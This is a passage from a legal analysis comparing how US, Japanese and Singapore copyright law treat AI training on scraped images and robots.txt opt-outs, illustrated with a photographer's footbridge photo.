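Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025, both in cases about books. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the claims over that library for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

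That warning seems to fit commercial photography well. A customer who just needs a picture of a footbridge may accept a generated one, whereas a reader who wants a particular novelist's next book probably won't accept a substitute. But both judges rejected the idea that authors suffer a relevant loss when a developer doesn't buy a training licence. A photographer who opts out to sell such licences therefore couldn't have relied on the lost licence fee in either court.

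*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) was the first appeal ruling on AI training. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, issued it on 29 September 2026. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine for legal research that competed with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. A contractor for ROSS wrote questions for about 25,000 training memos using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. Each memo also had four to six passages from judgments, marked as good or bad answers. The court held that the use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use.

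*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the court's reasoning on each factor. The last column compares that reasoning with the case of a developer who trains an image generator on the Lyon photographer's footbridge photo.

| Factor | The headnotes | The footbridge photo |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against ROSS: both products help lawyers find relevant law | Disputed: the developer will say the model makes new pictures, the photographer that it supplies the same customers |
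| Nature of the work | Slightly for ROSS: published and largely factual | Published, but more creative than a headnote |
| Amount taken | Against ROSS: each headnote is a complete work, and free judgments were available | The whole picture |
| Market effect | Against ROSS: it was building a substitute for Westlaw | Depends on evidence that generated pictures replace hers |

ROSS argued that it had used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. The court found this "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026) because the training served a competing research platform. ROSS could also have written its questions from ten million judgments that nobody owns. It used the headnotes because they were easier, which the court did not accept as a justification.

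Image developers would have a stronger argument that scraping is necessary, since no free collection of captioned pictures comes close to LAION-5B in size. But they could still train on a smaller licensed or public-domain collection, as Getty did with its own library, and a court would have to decide how much worse the resulting model must be for scraping to count as necessary.

The ruling concerned ROSS's system, which only returned passages from existing judgments. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. The decision also doesn't bind courts in New York or California, where copyright owners have brought most of the large cases. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that American courts had still not settled the question of AI training in early November.

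The next important ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling the combined suits of authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties asked him in September 2026 to decide on fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he allowed outside groups to file 56 briefs (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). The law firm Cleary Gottlieb expects such cases to depend on whether the models help people create new expression or replace the works they were trained on (*The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, 2026).

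### Andersen v Stability AI

The main American case about images, which the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists filed in January 2023, is moving slowly. The *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed that January, lists eight artists as plaintiffs against Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and DeviantArt, including the illustrators Karla Ortiz and Grzegorz Rutkowski. DeviantArt is a defendant because of its image generator, DreamUp. DeviantArt's noai label can play little part in the case because it came after the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

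In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims go ahead. According to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, two of the artists' theories are that the model is itself an infringing copy because it contains their works in transformed form, and that distributing the model therefore amounts to distributing the works. Orrick found both plausible but said they depend on whether the model contains the works in some form.

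The High Court's later ruling in London doesn't contradict this, because the artists, unlike Getty, claim that the model contains their works, though they still have to prove it.

The court had set the trial for September 2026, but the judge has instead scheduled a hearing for 17 February 2027 on whether he can decide some or all of the case without a trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows these cases, reported in *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026) that he moved the hearing from 4 November 2026 at Andersen's request. A fair use ruling on image generators in this case is therefore unlikely before spring 2027.

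Other image cases could overtake it. The same site's map, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), counted 139 American copyright suits against AI companies by the end of August, including Disney's against Midjourney. In April 2026 a judge in San Francisco let most of Getty's American claims against Stability go ahead, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026).

### What an ignored signal can still prove

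Few American judgments mention robots.txt. In the blog post *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, the law professor Eric Goldman reports that he searched a legal database and found 17 decisions that mention it or similar signals. Two of these decisions show how a signal can affect a copyright case without being part of the fair use test.

In *Field v Google* (2006), the writer Blake Field sued Google for showing stored copies of his web pages. Field knew that a "noarchive" tag would have prevented this and chose not to use it. The court treated that choice as an implied licence, meaning permission inferred from conduct. In *Associated Press v Meltwater* (2013), a news-monitoring company argued that it had an implied licence because the sites it scraped had not blocked its crawler. The New York judge rejected this argument because it would have forced owners to put up a signal to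 keep their rights.

An opt-out is useful under either approach, because a scraper can hardly infer permission from a site that has opted out. The scraper loses the defence of implied permission but can still argue fair use.

Bad faith is a weaker argument. In the ROSS case, the court noted that ROSS had tried to get into Westlaw with a law firm investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. It held that good faith, to whatever extent it still matters in fair use, counted against the company. A court might similarly fault a developer who deliberately switched off an opt-out check. But the Supreme Court has doubted whether bad faith has any role in the fair use test, and the Third Circuit had plenty of other reasons to rule against ROSS.

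An opt-out is more likely to affect the damages. American courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A developer that saw an opt-out and ignored it looks more like a wilful infringer, unless it honestly and reasonably believed that its use was fair.

The owner of a French photo can sue in the United States without registering it, but she can claim these fixed sums only if she registered it with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing it. The actual loss she could prove for a single picture would rarely justify the cost of a lawsuit. In an American court, registration would probably help the Lyon photographer more than any opt-out signal.

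### Ziff Davis and the attempt to treat robots.txt as a lock

Some copyright owners have looked for a legal claim that doesn't depend on the fair use test. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. Congress had in mind measures such as DVD encryption. Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable, CNET and IGN, argued that its robots.txt files were such a measure and that OpenAI had bypassed them.

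Ziff Davis said that after it blocked GPTBot by name, the crawler's activity rose on some of its sites, according to Courthouse News. In experiments by Liu and Kim and their colleagues, however, GPTBot stayed away from sites that banned it. The court didn't have to decide whether Ziff Davis was right, because at this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation.

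On 15 December 2025 Judge Stein dismissed the claim. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. He also held that disregarding a request isn't circumvention.

Ziff Davis tried again, alleging in more detail that reputable companies build crawlers that obey robots.txt by default, that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to rely on the file, and that OpenAI then reconfigured GPTBot after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Three days after the first ruling, Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to let the publisher add these claims. Under the DMCA, an access control must require visitors to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. Robots.txt doesn't do this, because it stops a bot only if the bot's maker has programmed it to read and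 obey the file.

A login page stops a crawler even if its programmer has never heard of login pages or robots.txt, because the server doesn't send the pictures without a password. Robots.txt doesn't stop that crawler, because the server sends the pictures to anyone who asks. Ziff Davis's best point was that robots.txt keeps most crawlers out in practice, but that depends on their operators choosing to obey it. Stein's reading also matches the disclaimer in the robots.txt standard.

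This ruling comes from one trial judge and covers one section of one statute. According to Eric Goldman's blog, it doesn't settle whether scrapers who ignore robots.txt break other laws, such as those on trespass and computer misuse, although scrapers are likely to cite it there too. Stein didn't consider firewalls or CAPTCHAs, which are more likely to count as access controls because a visitor must pass a check before the server sends the page.

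State law offers copyright owners little help against AI training. Stein also dismissed a claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself, because federal copyright law takes priority over such claims. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, traces this reasoning to earlier decisions, including Orrick's in the Andersen case. A claim that a scraper broke a website's terms could meet the same objection.

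### The rule against removing copyright information

Another section of the DMCA protects "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, and the terms and conditions for its use. It prohibits people from intentionally removing this information without authority, or distributing copies from which it is missing, if they know or have reason to know that this will help somebody infringe copyright or hide an infringement. A court can award $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, even if the work isn't registered.

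This looks promising for signals stored in the image file. The photographer's name in the copyright field is clearly covered, and a Data Mining field set to "prohibited" is arguably a term for the picture's use. Deleting both while preparing training data counts as removing them, but proving what the developer knew about the consequences is difficult.

In *Stevens v CoreLogic* (2018), real estate photographers sued a company whose software stripped the metadata from their pictures when agents uploaded them to property listings. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for the company because the photographers had not shown that it knew, or should have known, that the missing metadata would lead to infringement. A social platform that strips metadata from uploads to save space would have much the same defence.

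Courts have disagreed about how this section applies to AI training. Stein let Ziff Davis's claim over removed copyright information go ahead, according to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI* (2025). Another New York judge had dismissed a similar claim by the news site Raw Story because removing the information in private had not caused it any concrete harm, and Raw Story has appealed. In the Andersen case, Orrick dismissed the artists' claims under this section because the generated pictures were not identical to theirs. In an appeal by programmers against GitHub, the Ninth Circuit is considering whether the section requires identical copies.

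If the programmers win, the rule could become the strongest legal support in the United States for opt-outs embedded in image files. It would still protect only the label, so a developer that kept the label attached to the picture and trained on both would not violate it.

### The COPIED Act

A US Senate bill, the Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act (COPIED Act), would give provenance data much greater legal force. Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced it in July 2024. It lapsed with that Congress, and they reintroduced it in April 2025.

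The bill would have the government's standards institute, NIST, help develop standards for provenance information, which is machine-readable data about a work's origin and history, such as C2PA's signed records. It would bar anyone from knowingly using a copyrighted work with such information attached to train an AI system for commercial purposes without the owner's express and informed consent. The user would also have to follow the owner's terms, including any on payment. Owners, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could sue.

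Under the COPIED Act, the owner would not have to opt out. The presence of the photographer's signed record would be enough to require the developer to ask permission, whereas under the EU's rule the record matters only if it contains a reservation. The bill would also cover works from which the developer knows or should know that somebody unlawfully removed the provenance information, and it would forbid large platforms from removing it. It is the only proposal described here that deals directly with the social platform's copy, although a developer who finds a file without this information would often have a good argument that it could not have known about the removal.

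The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and does not appear to have advanced since. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Few pictures carry signed records, so the bill would protect hardly any photographs at first, but it would give owners a strong reason to start adding them.

### Japan's Article 30-4

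Japan has one of the most permissive statutes for AI training. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, lets anyone use a work in any way, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. One example listed in the article is data analysis, defined as extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing elements such as language, sounds or images from many works. The article applies to companies as well as researchers and contains no opt-out.

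The article is based on the idea that copyright exists to let owners charge people who read, watch or listen to their works. A program that measures the statistics of a billion photographs doesn't look at them in that sense. This reasoning fits a classifier that recognises bridges better than a generator whose customers will look at the images it produces.

Article 30-4 doesn't apply if a developer also wants its model to reproduce the expression in the training works, because the purpose then includes enjoyment. *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024), guidance by an expert committee for the government's Agency for Cultural Affairs, gives the example of additional training on a small set of works to make a model produce their creative expression. Merely imitating an artist's style is different, because copyright doesn't protect style.

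The other limit excludes uses that would "unreasonably prejudice" the owner's interests, given the nature and purpose of the work and the way it is used. The standard example is a database that its owner sells for data analysis, because a company that copied it without paying would destroy the market it was made for.

The committee thought that an owner's statement against AI training is not enough to trigger the limit, since the article allows copying regardless of the owner's wishes. But if a website blocks AI crawlers in robots.txt, and its past sales or preparations suggest that its owner will sell the contents as a database for analysis, a developer that gets around the block and copies the data in bulk would normally fall outside Article 30-4. The committee treated robots.txt as a technical measure that a crawler can circumvent, which is close to the argument that Judge Stein rejected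 in New York the following year.

The block matters there as evidence that the owner is keeping the data back for paying customers, so scraping it does the kind of harm that the article excludes. A hobby photographer with the same robots.txt file but no plans to sell data would gain nothing from it. The guidance doesn't bind courts, and it requires a database that is itself a copyrighted work, which means the owner must have selected or organised the contents creatively. A picture agency's searchable archive might qualify, but a folder of photos in date order probably wouldn't.

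Japan's parliament has not changed Article 30-4 since. The AI promotion law it passed in May 2025 covers research and government planning and does not change copyright law. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office published a draft voluntary code under which AI companies would disclose information such as an outline of their training data and crawlers, or explain why they had not.

A lawsuit by the newspapers Nikkei and Asahi may lead a court to consider robots.txt sooner. In August 2025 they sued the AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo, alleging among other things that it had ignored their robots.txt files. The case concerns articles that Perplexity retrieved to answer users' questions. This use is harder to defend under Article 30-4 than training, because the answers can pass the articles' expression on to readers.

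### Singapore's exception for computational data analysis

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 has an exception for "computational data analysis" in sections 243 and 244. The term covers using a program to extract and analyse information from a work, and using a work as an example to improve how a program handles that type of data. The Act's own illustration is the use of images to train a program to recognise images. That describes a classifier, but the definition doesn't exclude generators. Companies can use the exception, and it has no opt-out. It does have several conditions:

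- The developer must make the copy for data analysis, or to prepare the work for it, and must not use it for anything else.
- It may not supply the copy to others, except to verify its results or for joint research.
- It must have lawful access to the material it copies.
- If the source is itself an infringing copy, the developer must not know this. If the source is a flagrantly infringing website, the developer must also have had no reasonable way of knowing that.

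LAION's method would still work under Singapore's rule on supplying copies, because LAION publishes links and deletes the pictures, but a research group that shared the image files would generally break the rule.

Section 187 makes a contract term void if it excludes or restricts this exception. A website's terms therefore can't take away a developer's right to analyse its pictures, even if the developer clicked "I agree". Singapore's rule protects every commercial developer, whereas the EU's similar rule covers only research organisations and cultural institutions under Article 3.

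Lawful access is the only condition through which an owner can keep a picture out. The Act's two examples of unlawful access are getting around a paywall and breaking a database's terms of use, other than terms that section 187 makes void. A term that says "no data analysis" is void, and one that limits access to paying subscribers is valid, but it's less clear whether a ban on all automated access is valid. An owner would say the ban regulates how visitors reach the site. A developer would reply that it is in effect a ban on analysis, because nobody can analyse a million pictures by hand. The developer seems to have the better argument, because section 187 also catches terms that restrict the exception indirectly.

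Singapore's Copyright Act doesn't mention robots.txt, and section 187, which voids contract terms that restrict permitted uses, doesn't apply because the file isn't a contract. A scraper that ignores robots.txt on an open website doesn't bypass a paywall or breach an agreement. A court could still decide that access against a clear technical instruction is unlawful, but that would let owners use robots.txt to impose restrictions that the Act doesn't let them impose by contract. No Singapore court appears to have ruled on the point.

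### The footbridge photo in the three countries

If a company copies the footbridge photo from the photographer's website to train a commercial image generator, even though her robots.txt clearly disallows it, the legal result depends on where the company's servers are, as in the Getty case.

| | United States | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an exception for the copying? | Possibly, if a court finds fair use | Normally yes | Normally yes |
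| Does her opt-out remove the exception? | No | Only as part of a block around a database that she sells or plans to sell for analysis | Probably not |
| What else can it do? | Rebut an implied licence and help to prove wilful infringement | Help to show that a market for the data exists | Very little |
| What would protect her better? | A login or firewall, and registration of the photo | Selling a dataset and blocking crawlers from it | A paywall |

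In the United States, her claim depends on whether the copying was fair use. Her case is stronger than Thomson Reuters's on the nature of the work but weaker on proof of harm, because ROSS openly advertised itself as a rival to Westlaw, whereas she would have to show that customers bought generated images of bridges instead of hers. If the company is one of the four that have promised to honour the shared training token, she could also point to that promise, though it gives her no new copyright claim.

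In Japan she could improve her position by joining an agency that licenses pictures for AI training and blocks crawlers from its archive. A company that scraped the whole archive would risk losing the protection of Article 30-4. But if she also keeps the picture on her open website, a company can copy it from there without the same risk, because a single photo isn't a database.

Singapore leaves her the least room to opt out. She can put the full-size picture behind a paywall and show visitors only a small version, but a developer may legally copy that version. Many image generators train on 512-by-512-pixel pictures, so the small version might well be all the developer needs.

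In these countries, the copy on the social platform is nearly as well protected as the one on her own site, because her opt-out does so little for the original. American fair use applies to both copies, and so does Article 30-4 in Japan. In Singapore, the platform's copy would fall outside the exception if the client had posted it without her permission and the developer knew this. The developer might know because she had written to tell it, and that letter would protect her more there than the signals on her website.
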